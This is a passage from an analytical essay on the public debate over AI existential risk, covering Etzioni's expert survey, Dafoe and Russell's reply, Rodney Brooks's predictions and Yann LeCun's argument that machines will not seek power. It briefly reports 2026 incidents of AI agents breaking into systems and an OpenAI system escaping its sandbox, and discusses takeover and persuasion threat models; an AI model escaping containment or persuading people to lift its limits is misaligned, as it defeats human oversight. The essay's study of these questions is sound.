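| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
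| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

(The years are medians and the last two columns are averages.)

Etzioni's complaint about Greece is weak. The two groups with a Greek connection gave median dates of 2048 and 2050 for a 50% chance, almost the same as the most-cited authors' date, so they do not explain why the overall figure was as early as 2040. The better objection is that 72 of the 170 replies came from the general intelligence conferences. People who have chosen to work on general AI are likely to think it achievable fairly soon, and this group gave the earliest date and replied at the highest rate.

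The answers about harm also differ by group. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts see about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The two conference groups gave 35% and 36%, but the Greek association gave 19% and the most-cited authors 21%, so the figure for technical researchers is closer to one in five. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the respondents there knew who was asking and may have been drawn by an interest in the risks. Muehlhauser used only the most-cited authors in his 2014 World Economic Forum article. He reported that they considered a good result on balance most likely, at 40%, and gave existential catastrophe "just 8%", though that is a very high probability for the possible end of humanity.

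Many sceptics probably refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering such a biased questionnaire and that the exercise was a waste of time. To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply, and three did. Two of the three were from the most-cited group, and both expected human-level AI earlier than that group's median. This gives no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are far too few to settle the question. They asked readers to take the results "with some grains of salt" and said they had wanted to measure opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions.

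The people who did reply were not all enthusiasts or alarmists. Bart Selman, for example, had told *Popular Science* that an AI takeover was not a big worry for him. He described recent successes as "both exciting and somewhat concerning" in a signed comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

Müller and Bostrom mention a much earlier poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported in 1973. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Etzioni could easily have added a similar question to his survey, and it would have tested his headline directly.

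### The reply

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell first objected that a survey about when superintelligence would arrive could not refute Bostrom, because his argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

Dafoe and Russell then turned to the subtitle's claim that if you ask "the people who should really know", few believe AI is a threat. They wrote that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. This is correct, and it is enough to show that the survey does not support the headline. Even if all 80 Fellows had answered "in more than 25 years", their answers would not show how many of them were worried.

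Russell, one of the best-known academics warning about AI risk, was among the Fellows who answered the survey, and he had chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's argument therefore counted him among the experts who saw no threat, which Dafoe and Russell called a complete misreading of his response. Bostrom would apparently have chosen "more than 25 years" too, since he had written that the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to later dates. Dafoe, Russell and Etzioni did not know how many of the other 53 Fellows who gave that answer were also worried.

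Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys were consistent. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had given dates over 25 years away for an even chance of human-level AI, so most people would be expected to put superintelligence even later. Müller and Bostrom's figures support this, though only narrowly for the four groups together. The overall median was 2040, which was 27 or 28 years away when they asked but only 24 years away when Etzioni did. The most-cited authors are a better comparison with the Fellows, and their median was 2050, 34 years away when Etzioni asked. These leading researchers would mostly have chosen "more than 25 years" in his survey, but they also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, about a decade after Müller and Bostrom surveyed them.

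"Entirely consistent" still goes a little too far. A quarter of the Fellows said superintelligence would never come, and the older survey has no close equivalent. Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The questions differ, since a person can expect human-level AI and doubt that anything much more intelligent will follow. But the Fellows may well have been more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, in which case Etzioni had found something new.

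Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The number is right, since 60 of the 80 Fellows chose a date, however distant, but "inevitable" is wrong because the survey offered no answer such as "perhaps". Dafoe and Russell's headline mocked the original and would have misled readers in much the same way.

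Dafoe and Russell next argued that distant dangers still matter, since ignoring every catastrophic risk more than 25 years away would mean ignoring those of climate change. This shows that the missing third step in Etzioni's argument is false as a general rule. But AI and climate change are less alike when it comes to deciding what to do. Conitzer had noted earlier in 2016 that scientists can make reasonable predictions about global warming or asteroids over such periods, and that nobody can do this for AI. Governments also know what causes climate change and can measure whether they are reducing it. Someone could accept everything Dafoe and Russell wrote about distant risks and still doubt, as Ng did, that any useful work could be done yet.

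Etzioni had ended by complaining that predictions of doom often overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people managed to control AI. They compared the complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. An engineer who wants the electricity has every reason to prevent a meltdown. Their reply answers Etzioni's complaint, but it is weaker against his 2014 point that fear could lead people to constrain AI, because public alarm about nuclear accidents can stop power stations from being built, whatever the engineers want.

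Dafoe and Russell warned against saying that a technology will never come. They repeated an example Russell had used before: Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The example is relevant to the 20 Fellows who said "never", because it shows that even the most eminent expert in a field can be wrong about what is possible. It is less relevant to the 54 who said "more than 25 years", since they had not ruled anything out.

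Rutherford's case also cannot show how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology. People remember it because events proved him wrong so quickly, while experts who doubted a technology that never appeared are mostly forgotten. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake, as when the Dartmouth organisers expected major progress in one summer. A fair estimate would have to count both kinds of mistake. But Dafoe and Russell don't need the case to be typical, because even a small chance of a sudden breakthrough justifies some preparation if the consequences could be as bad as they feared.

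### How well the reply's own figures hold up

Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Readers cannot check the claim about "more than half" against the published paper, because Müller and Bostrom printed only averages. For the most-cited authors, the average chances of the two outcomes add up to 21%, but this does not show how many respondents gave 15% or more. If six of the 29 had answered 100% and the other 23 had answered zero, the average would have been the same, and only a fifth of the group would have seen any danger. Dafoe and Russell's claim is plausible, since such an extreme split is unlikely and they may have calculated the figure from the raw data, which Müller and Bostrom had put online.

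The claim is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom sent his questions to 100 highly cited researchers and only 29 answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. If Etzioni's 80 replies are too few to represent the whole field, so are 29. The 15% also covers any outcome that would be bad on balance, which might include mass unemployment or a more unequal society. The same people gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

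Nobody had good evidence in 2016 of what AI researchers in general thought about existential risk. Etzioni surveyed a fairly good sample but asked the wrong question. Müller and Bostrom's question was better, but their sample was small and partly self-selected. Later surveys asked far more researchers about both timelines and risks. Dafoe and Russell were justified in saying that many prominent experts recognised the risk, but the magazine briefly overstated this in its headline. AI Impacts listed their reply in 2019 as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a title that attributes to "the experts" what Dafoe and Russell had said about themselves.

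Another weakness is that most of the reply concerns the surveys, which Dafoe and Russell themselves regarded as beside the point. They explained the reason for worrying in only a sentence or two near the end, so a reader following the exchange for its percentages might easily have missed the real disagreement. They wrote that the risk does not require a malevolent or conscious machine. It comes from using an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results would be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse. They added that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved. Their argument directly challenges what Etzioni had written in 2014, because a machine that never invents a purpose of its own could still cause harm by pursuing objectives that people supply.

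### What Etzioni conceded

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appeared below the reply. He said he was delighted that he, Dafoe and Russell seemed to agree on three matters, the first of which was personal attacks. He apologised for quoting the Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he had not meant to endorse the comparison, and that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by e-mail.

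Etzioni then said that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". His data were unique, but they were about dates, and he did not address the main objection by explaining how they could show what the Fellows thought about the threat. He also did not mention Russell's answer or the comparison with climate change. He wrote that he differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details and that "time will tell".

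Finally, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. This was a larger concession than it looks, because in September he had written that the frightening headlines were strongly influenced by "the work of one man", and now he blamed the people who wrote about that work. He may even have conceded too much, since one of the headlines he had complained about, from The Guardian, compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, and Bostrom made that comparison himself in a passage quoted by BioEdge.

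Etzioni added that a recent White House report on AI had partly relieved his concern about the coverage. But the report also discussed open technical problems in AI safety, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, Muehlhauser's former institute. The same post quotes President Obama, who thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off but saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show it approaching. Etzioni similarly proposed a list of warning signs in 2020, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*.

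The exchange did not change Etzioni's public message much. AI2's *Oren Etzioni* lists a TEDx talk on 19 November, less than three weeks after his response, called "Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us", which is almost the title of his 2014 essay.

### Etzioni from 2023 to 2026

In 2016 Etzioni told Carmichael that programs such as AlphaGo were "narrow, highly engineered systems", and that researchers would have to find a way to make one system work across a broad range of tasks. By the end of 2023 chatbots were doing this. On GeekWire's podcast *NY Times vs. Microsoft*, he said the year's biggest surprise was that AI "used to be narrow" and that general tools had now emerged. He credited them with a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". The surprise concerned the same limitation he had used to explain why human-level AI was far away, though a general tool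 can still be well short of human level, let alone superintelligence.

His calculator example has also become harder to use. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), Etzioni describes getting so tired of carrying out ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it which of them was working for the other. He thinks the attempt to close the gap between systems that talk and systems that act defines the present moment in AI. Companies are now deliberately combining intelligence with autonomy, because people want software that does the work. Etzioni can still say that the two are different, because a system that acts for its user need not have any purposes of its own.

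In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed break-ins by AI agents within three weeks. Etzioni's column about them, "Murphy's Law of AI", is summarised alongside his *An Opinionated Glossary of AI*. He called the incidents entirely predictable and argued that better alignment, meaning training systems to act more as people want, would not prevent the next one. He wants developers to limit what an agent can access.

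In October 2026 Etzioni debated the risks with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That summer an OpenAI system had broken out of its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, they disagreed about whether this was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI systems should have only the access they need and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

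The second point differs from Etzioni's worry in 2014 that fear would lead people to constrain AI, but he did not change his mind suddenly. The University of Washington list includes a 2017 article on how to regulate AI and a 2019 article arguing for an international AI treaty. He has long accepted rules for AI while rejecting the idea that it will turn against people.

Calling the breakout human error does not really conflict with Dafoe and Russell's argument. They too attribute the mistake to people, who give a capable system an objective without foreseeing how it will pursue it. Etzioni's remedy is sensible and companies can apply it now, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system has the right goals. The remedy does depend on people being able to enforce the limits they set. Careful developers can reasonably hope to do that with the agents of 2026, but Hinton fears a machine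 clever enough to persuade someone to lift those limits.

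## Rodney Brooks and the public quarrels of 2017

Brooks, who had answered Etzioni's survey, gave far more exact dates on his own website. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of predictions about cars, AI, robots and spaceflight, nearly all with a year, and he has scored them every January since. His forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have held up much better than those of most company executives. He did not foresee language models, which matter more to the argument about existential risk than robots or cars do.

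### The essay of November 2014

Brooks first dismissed the warnings at length in an essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics. Robohub also carries the essay, as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that a deep learning program could recognise a cat in a picture but did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He added that deep learning did not give a machine any goals or wants.

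Brooks's best example was the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, which he thought might have more will of its own than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer senses dirt in the airflow. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist. Brooks did not expect faster computers to give robots that kind of understanding. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that took new mathematics as well as more computing power.

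Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo human ones, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought developing these abilities would probably take centuries. The list is sensible for a machine that hates people. Bostrom's paperclip system would also need to outwit people, but it would not need ill will.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for correcting myths about current AI but objected that he had barely addressed Bostrom's argument. It quoted Russell's earlier reply to Brooks and others, which explained mathematically how a badly chosen objective can do harm. When a system's objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. For example, a program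 told only to cut a factory's costs has no reason to limit pollution. If people care about one of the omitted quantities, the solution that best meets the objective may be terrible for them.

Brooks was also inconsistent about dates. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", yet he said that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. Sotala rightly replied in a comment that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. The study gave no reason to exempt Brooks from its finding about experts.

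### Musk, Zuckerberg and the roboticists

Reporters soon began to treat Brooks as an authority who could settle the dispute over AI risk. In 2014, Motherboard set him against Musk and Hawking and called his essay an "internet suplex", after a wrestling throw. In June 2016, the Boston radio station WBUR introduced its interview with him, *'We Hardly Understand Anything'*, by promising that he would explain why Hawking and Musk "are wrong to fear the future of robots".

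Demand for experts to judge the debate over AI risk grew after 15 July 2017, when Musk spoke to US state governors in Rhode Island. Nevada's governor asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to WEKU's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Musk replied seriously that robots would do everything better than people, but said he was worried about more than jobs. Morris's *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017) reported the same day that he had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted his argument for regulating AI early, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late.

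That week the technology site TechCrunch asked Brooks whether he agreed. *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), a blog post, reproduces much of the interview. Brooks named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees among the people calling AI an existential threat, and said of them all that "they don't work in AI themselves". He said that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to turn anything into a working product. He thought Musk and others had watched AlphaGo win at Go and assumed it must be clever at other things too, as they might reasonably assume of a person.

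The interviewer objected that Musk was worried about what AI would become, not how clever it already was. Brooks replied that a regulation either changes something now or has no point. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked, and suggested starting with self-driving Teslas. This was a fair challenge to a vague proposal, but it did not answer the interviewer's objection. A government could also change behavior now, without knowing what a dangerous machine will look like, by requiring developers to report what they are building and what their tests find.

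Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* covered an event TechCrunch held at MIT two days after Musk's speech. The article quotes Brooks; Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute; and Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics. All three worked for companies that built or studied robots and thought the fears were overblown. The article mentions Musk, Gates and Hawking as being worried but quotes no AI researcher who shared their concern, so a reader would naturally conclude that celebrities were worried and experts were not. It says that Musk's OpenAI was trying to develop safe AI, but not that AI researchers worked there.

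The headline is also slightly wrong. Of the three men's quoted remarks, only Brooks's is about regulation, and he was proposing to regulate Teslas. He told TechCrunch that driverless cars would need a whole set of rules that people had not begun to think about. The article's "Bottom Line" is Brady's statement that "We will always be in charge of our technology." Brady may be right, but Musk disputed exactly this, and the article gives no reason to believe it. The piece accurately reports what three people said at an event, but it is a poor guide to what experts thought.

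The Argentine newspaper El Cronista retold the interview under a headline that inflated Brooks's standing, calling him the greatest expert in artificial intelligence. The headline also had him accusing Musk of "selling smoke", a Spanish idiom for selling hype.

The following weekend a user asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's remarks during a live video. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he found "pretty irresponsible". By Tuesday Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, and the press was covering the reply, as in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017). Neither man's remark contained an argument about AI. Zuckerberg employed AI researchers but, like Musk, was not one, so by Brooks's standard neither was qualified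 to judge.

### Whether the warners worked in AI

Brooks's claim was true of the people he named, since Hawking and Rees were physicists by training and Musk ran companies. But it was false by 2017 as a description of everyone who had warned about AI. Russell, Legg, McAllester and Sutton, all on Scott Alexander's 2015 list, were established AI researchers. Brooks had particular reason to know about Russell, who had answered him nearly three years earlier.

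Within two months Brooks gave a different account, in which the concern started inside the field and outsiders exaggerated it. In an essay on his website, Brooks (2017) criticised an unnamed man who had recently argued, at a major AI conference in Melbourne, for research on how to prove mathematically that AI systems share human goals. The description fits Russell. Brooks complained that researchers found an interesting problem and promoted it as urgent by "throwing their well known voices" behind it, after which hangers-on turned it into an existential threat.

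In November 2018 the technology think tank ITIF (2018) was still repeating the simpler version, contrasting Musk with the computer scientists who "actually build and study AI" and who, it said, had "a completely different view".

A more modest claim would have been reasonable. People who have turned research into products know how many things go wrong on the way, and may better predict how fast machines will spread. That experience is much less relevant to whether a very capable machine with a badly specified objective would be dangerous.

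### The seven errors

The same essay listed seven mistakes Brooks thought people made about the future of AI. A shorter version appeared in MIT Technology Review that October, and a reprinted extract is online as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

| Error | The mistake | One of his examples | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | Expecting too much of a technology soon and too little later | GPS, which the US nearly cancelled several times before it became indispensable | Timing |
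| Imagining magic | Treating an unknown technology as if it had no limits | Isaac Newton trying to guess what an iPhone can do | The danger itself |
| Performance and competence | Assuming that a machine good at one task has the related skills a person would have | A program that labels a photo of people playing Frisbee but has no idea whether a Frisbee is edible | Timing |
| Suitcase words | Using a word such as "learn", which covers many human abilities, for a machine that has a sliver of one | Programs that "play" Go without knowing what a game is | Timing |
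| Exponentials | Assuming that fast growth will continue | The memory of iPods | Timing, and the speed of any intelligence explosion |
| Hollywood scenarios | Imagining one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world | A film in which a man with a robot servant reads a printed newspaper | The danger itself |
| Speed of deployment | Assuming that new technology spreads at once | Factories still running Windows 3.0, from 1990 | Timing, and how much a machine could control |

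On his website, Brooks applied these errors to four kinds of prediction: general AI, the singularity, machines with misaligned values, and evil machines that dislike people. The magazine's opening drops this division and merges the last two kinds into AI with different values that "might try to destroy us".

Brooks replied directly to the paperclip example that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. But a machine can understand a goal without having it, and Ng's later assurance that AI systems know what people want has the same gap. Brooks also called mathematical proof of safety "a vain hope", and remarked that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them, but horses were never cleverer than their owners. If such proofs are impossible, people lose one possible safeguard, which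 doesn't make AI safer.

Brooks's warning against treating future AI as magic is stronger. When he doubted the danger, people told him he did not understand how powerful general AI would be, and he rightly answered that this was not an argument. Nobody can refute a claim about a machine with unlimited powers. But not knowing a machine's limits is no evidence that they are low. Brooks imagines showing Newton an iPhone. Newton might have wrongly supposed that it could turn lead into gold, but Brooks also asks whether he would have guessed that it could reach people anywhere in the world.

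The point about Hollywood is probably his best argument about the danger itself. He wrote that there would be annoying machines first, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, long before any machine wanted to destroy humanity, and that people would gain experience and adapt along the way. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 fit this picture fairly well, since they alarmed people but did limited damage. But his argument, like Ng's comparison with Mars, depends on dangerous machines arriving slowly and visibly.

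Brooks's iPod example uses real figures. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes in 2003 and twice as much each year until 2007, when it was 160. At that rate, a 2017 model would have had about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. TechCrunch (2024) reports that Brooks later used the same example against people who expected each new version of ChatGPT to be much better than the last. The example shows that steady growth can stop suddenly, but iPod storage stopped growing because customers could already carry all their music, and it is hard to imagine companies deciding that they have enough intelligence. Brooks's better point was that progress in AI came from isolated discoveries, with no law for predicting the next one, and that unpredictability makes a sudden jump as hard to rule out as a long pause.

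Brooks knew deployment well. He described new factories whose controllers still imitated the electrical relays of the 1960s, where consultants and electricians needed weeks to change the flow of information. He concluded that a machine commandeering the world to make paperclips was a "nutty fantasy", since people would be worrying about physical wiring for decades. But he noted that companies can release new software almost hourly at close to no cost. A system that worked through the internet, or by persuading people, would not need to rewire a factory first.

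One reader commented that similar arguments could dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there was data for global warming but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. In the essay he had written that general AI was of course possible in principle, and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise. So he doubted the step from human-level AI to something much cleverer. He was entitled to ask for evidence of that step, but the fact that nobody has yet built such a machine is weak evidence that it is impossible.

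### The predictions of January 2018

Brooks wanted people to be able to hold him to account, so he gave most of his predictions one of three labels. "NET 2028" means that the event will not happen before 2028. "BY 2027" means that it will happen by 2027. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when he will be 95. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which makes them much riskier.

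This was a great improvement on "hundreds of years", though the notation favours a pessimist. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score so far. It is therefore fairest to compare Brooks with people who were giving dates at the same time, and he did very well against them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that he had collected from industry executives by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

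| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into obvious patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Fluent conversation, but in Brooks's view no adequate memory |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration in which a home robot manages even one step |
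| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
| A driverless taxi with free choice of stops in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Something very similar in San Francisco in 2024 |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well overall but were slightly too optimistic. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared the 2028 date safe eighteen months early for parcel robots and for robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed. Nineteen of his predictions were still open. Newspapers were still quoting him against Musk, now over humanoid robots. He called Musk's vision of robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot says Elon*).

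His prediction about taxis was his clearest mistake in the other direction. Brooks conceded that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected to arrive eight years later. He did not count the prediction as a failure, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. In 2025 he had added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases like this. His objection is reasonable, since during a power cut in San Francisco that December, Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. Still, passengers were riding in cars with nobody at the wheel, and a neutral judge would probably mark the prediction as too pessimistic.

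### What he missed about language models

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks asks whether he saw language models coming and answers, "No and yes." He had correctly predicted that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key ideas were already in print. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, had come out in June 2017. He admits that the exact year was luck and that he had no idea what the big thing would be.

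Even this score is a little generous, because his prediction was about something "beyond deep learning" and, as he explains in his scorecard, language models are deep learning on a much larger scale. In 2018, a commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann, presumably LeCun, had told him that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he meant only that the hype around it would collapse and shift to something new.

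Brooks has never had to grade his worst forecast, because it was not in his tables of predictions. Below the AI predictions, he wrote in 2018 that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things humans can do, and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put the field "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence, but admitted that he had made up the number. In early 2022 he still thought that AI was "back in phlogiston land", according to New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022). Phlogiston was the substance that chemists believed in before they understood burning. ChatGPT came out that November, a single program that could translate, write essays, explain jokes and write code.

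In 2017 Brooks argued that self-improving AI was a long way off because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course. By January 2026 he reported "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. Coding is narrow compared with everything people do, but it is the skill he had used to argue that an intelligence explosion was far away.

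Brooks's successful predictions were mostly about machines that have to move through the physical world, and his misses were about language and software. His record is therefore more reassuring if a dangerous AI needs a body. In 2014 Brooks thought it would need dexterous hands or other tools that could outdo people's. If so, the slow progress of robots is real protection. But Hinton thinks a system able to manipulate people could use their hands instead.

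In 2014 Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time, but by 2026 he expected most of the work to be in controlling AI. He predicts that the main contest of the next decade will be over mechanisms to keep language models "boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet, and he writes that companies cannot simply release the models as they come out of training. He is concerned about false citations and bad code, not extinction. He complains that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true, and he once lost time to Apple programming commands that ChatGPT had invented.

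## Yann LeCun's argument that machines will not want to dominate

Yann LeCun often made Brooks's main argument, that dangerous machines were a long way off, but he also made one that would apply even if they were close. He said that people want power because evolution gave them the desire for it, and that a machine will have no such desire unless someone builds it in. The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any other goal. By 2019 LeCun had more or less accepted the logic of that reply and argued instead that engineers would include safeguards. This position is more reasonable but less reassuring, because it makes safety depend on the engineers' work.

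### Hype, fog and friction

LeCun's first well-known warning was about exaggeration. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," he wrote on Google+ in 2013, as quoted by Slate Star Codex. According to *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), he was complaining about people who made wild claims, often to impress investors. A Slate article later cited the post to criticise Musk's talk of demons, although LeCun had been objecting to promises of success rather than predictions of disaster.

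In February 2014, five months before Bostrom's book came out, Piatetsky asked LeCun whether AI would reach the singularity (*Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, 2014). LeCun said that machines would eventually rival humans in intelligence. But he compared research to driving in thick fog on what feels like a motorway and is really a car park with a brick wall at the end. He said researchers had hit that wall with several earlier methods and might hit it again with deep learning.

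He also had a mathematical objection. Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If friction increases as it grows, the curve becomes a sigmoid, an S-shape that looks exponential at first and then flattens. LeCun thought that AI could be on either curve, and that futurists left out the friction. The singularity, as he understood it, requires faster than exponential growth, because the curve has to approach infinity at a particular date.

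Bostrom's argument requires only a machine far more capable than people. LeCun is surely right that nothing grows forever, but growth can level off well above the human level, and he gave no reason to think the limit is low.

In his interviews of early 2015, LeCun mostly talked about how far off any danger was. He told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that there was no reason to worry about the singularity yet, and he told Popular Science that even a very unlikely uprising deserved precautions and ethics panels. Popular Science also reported that he distinguished intelligence from autonomy, which began his argument about drives. He made that argument more plainly in a remark that Russell quotes: "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." In his view, AIs would have such destructive emotions only if people built them in.

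In early 2016 LeCun wrote a Facebook post enclosed in mock computer tags labelled "not being really serious". He said a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. If somebody did build a malevolent general AI, he said, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because the general AI would be busy taking over the world.

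In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) assumed that LeCun was joking about the killer AI and answered his other points. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, and pointed out that he and Bostrom had always said so. He explained that the worry was about machines harming people incidentally while pursuing some other goal, and that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence. By 2018, however, LeCun was using the killer AI as a serious argument.

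### Where the line about testosterone comes from

LeCun made this argument at least twice in 2018. In the World Science Festival panel discussion *Teach Your Robots Well*, he said that people easily assume intelligent machines will have every other human characteristic too. Even among humans, he said, the desire to take over is not linked to intelligence: "It's correlated with testosterone probably." He added, perhaps half in jest, that stupid people have more reason to want to be chief, because they need others to feed them.

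He repeated the point to Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, saying that a wish to rule the world is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. He clearly implied in both places that computers lack testosterone, though he did not say so outright.

Max Tegmark, also on the panel, agreed that the Terminator scenario was silly but raised a different danger. A company with human-level AI could replace 40,000 engineers with 40,000 faster AI engineers that never took breaks, and might soon become extremely powerful. Even if the machines obeyed perfectly, a few unelected people could end up in charge of the planet. LeCun's argument does not address this danger, because those people would have the drives that evolution gave them.

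Ford put Bostrom's argument to LeCun that the danger lies in a machine pursuing a goal in a harmful way, not in an innate wish to rule. LeCun replied that it was unrealistic to imagine that people clever enough to build general AI would start by telling it to make as many paperclips as possible. He also doubted that engineers would have to specify a machine's values correctly in advance. Humans are born with a few fixed drives and learn most of their values, and he thought people could train machines the way they raise children. He said that worrying now was like worrying about brakes before anyone had invented the engine, which was much harder to invent.

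The comparison with children is less convincing than it sounds, because a child already has much of what moral education relies on, including a wish for approval, and is smaller and weaker than its parents for years. LeCun argues that machines will not inherit human drives. If he is right, they will also lack the helpful drives, and engineers will have to supply those too.

### The argument in September 2019

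LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the fullest version of the case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It comes down to four claims:

1. The drives to survive and dominate are products of natural selection.
2. Intelligence does not produce them. It is a tool, "any more than horns do" being the authors' comparison.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they have whatever goals people give them.
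4. Therefore, machines will try to take over only if somebody builds the drive in.

Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not bring particular goals with it, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. LeCun and Zador found the idea reassuring because it means people can choose a machine's goal, but Bostrom worried that a very clever machine might keep a badly chosen one.

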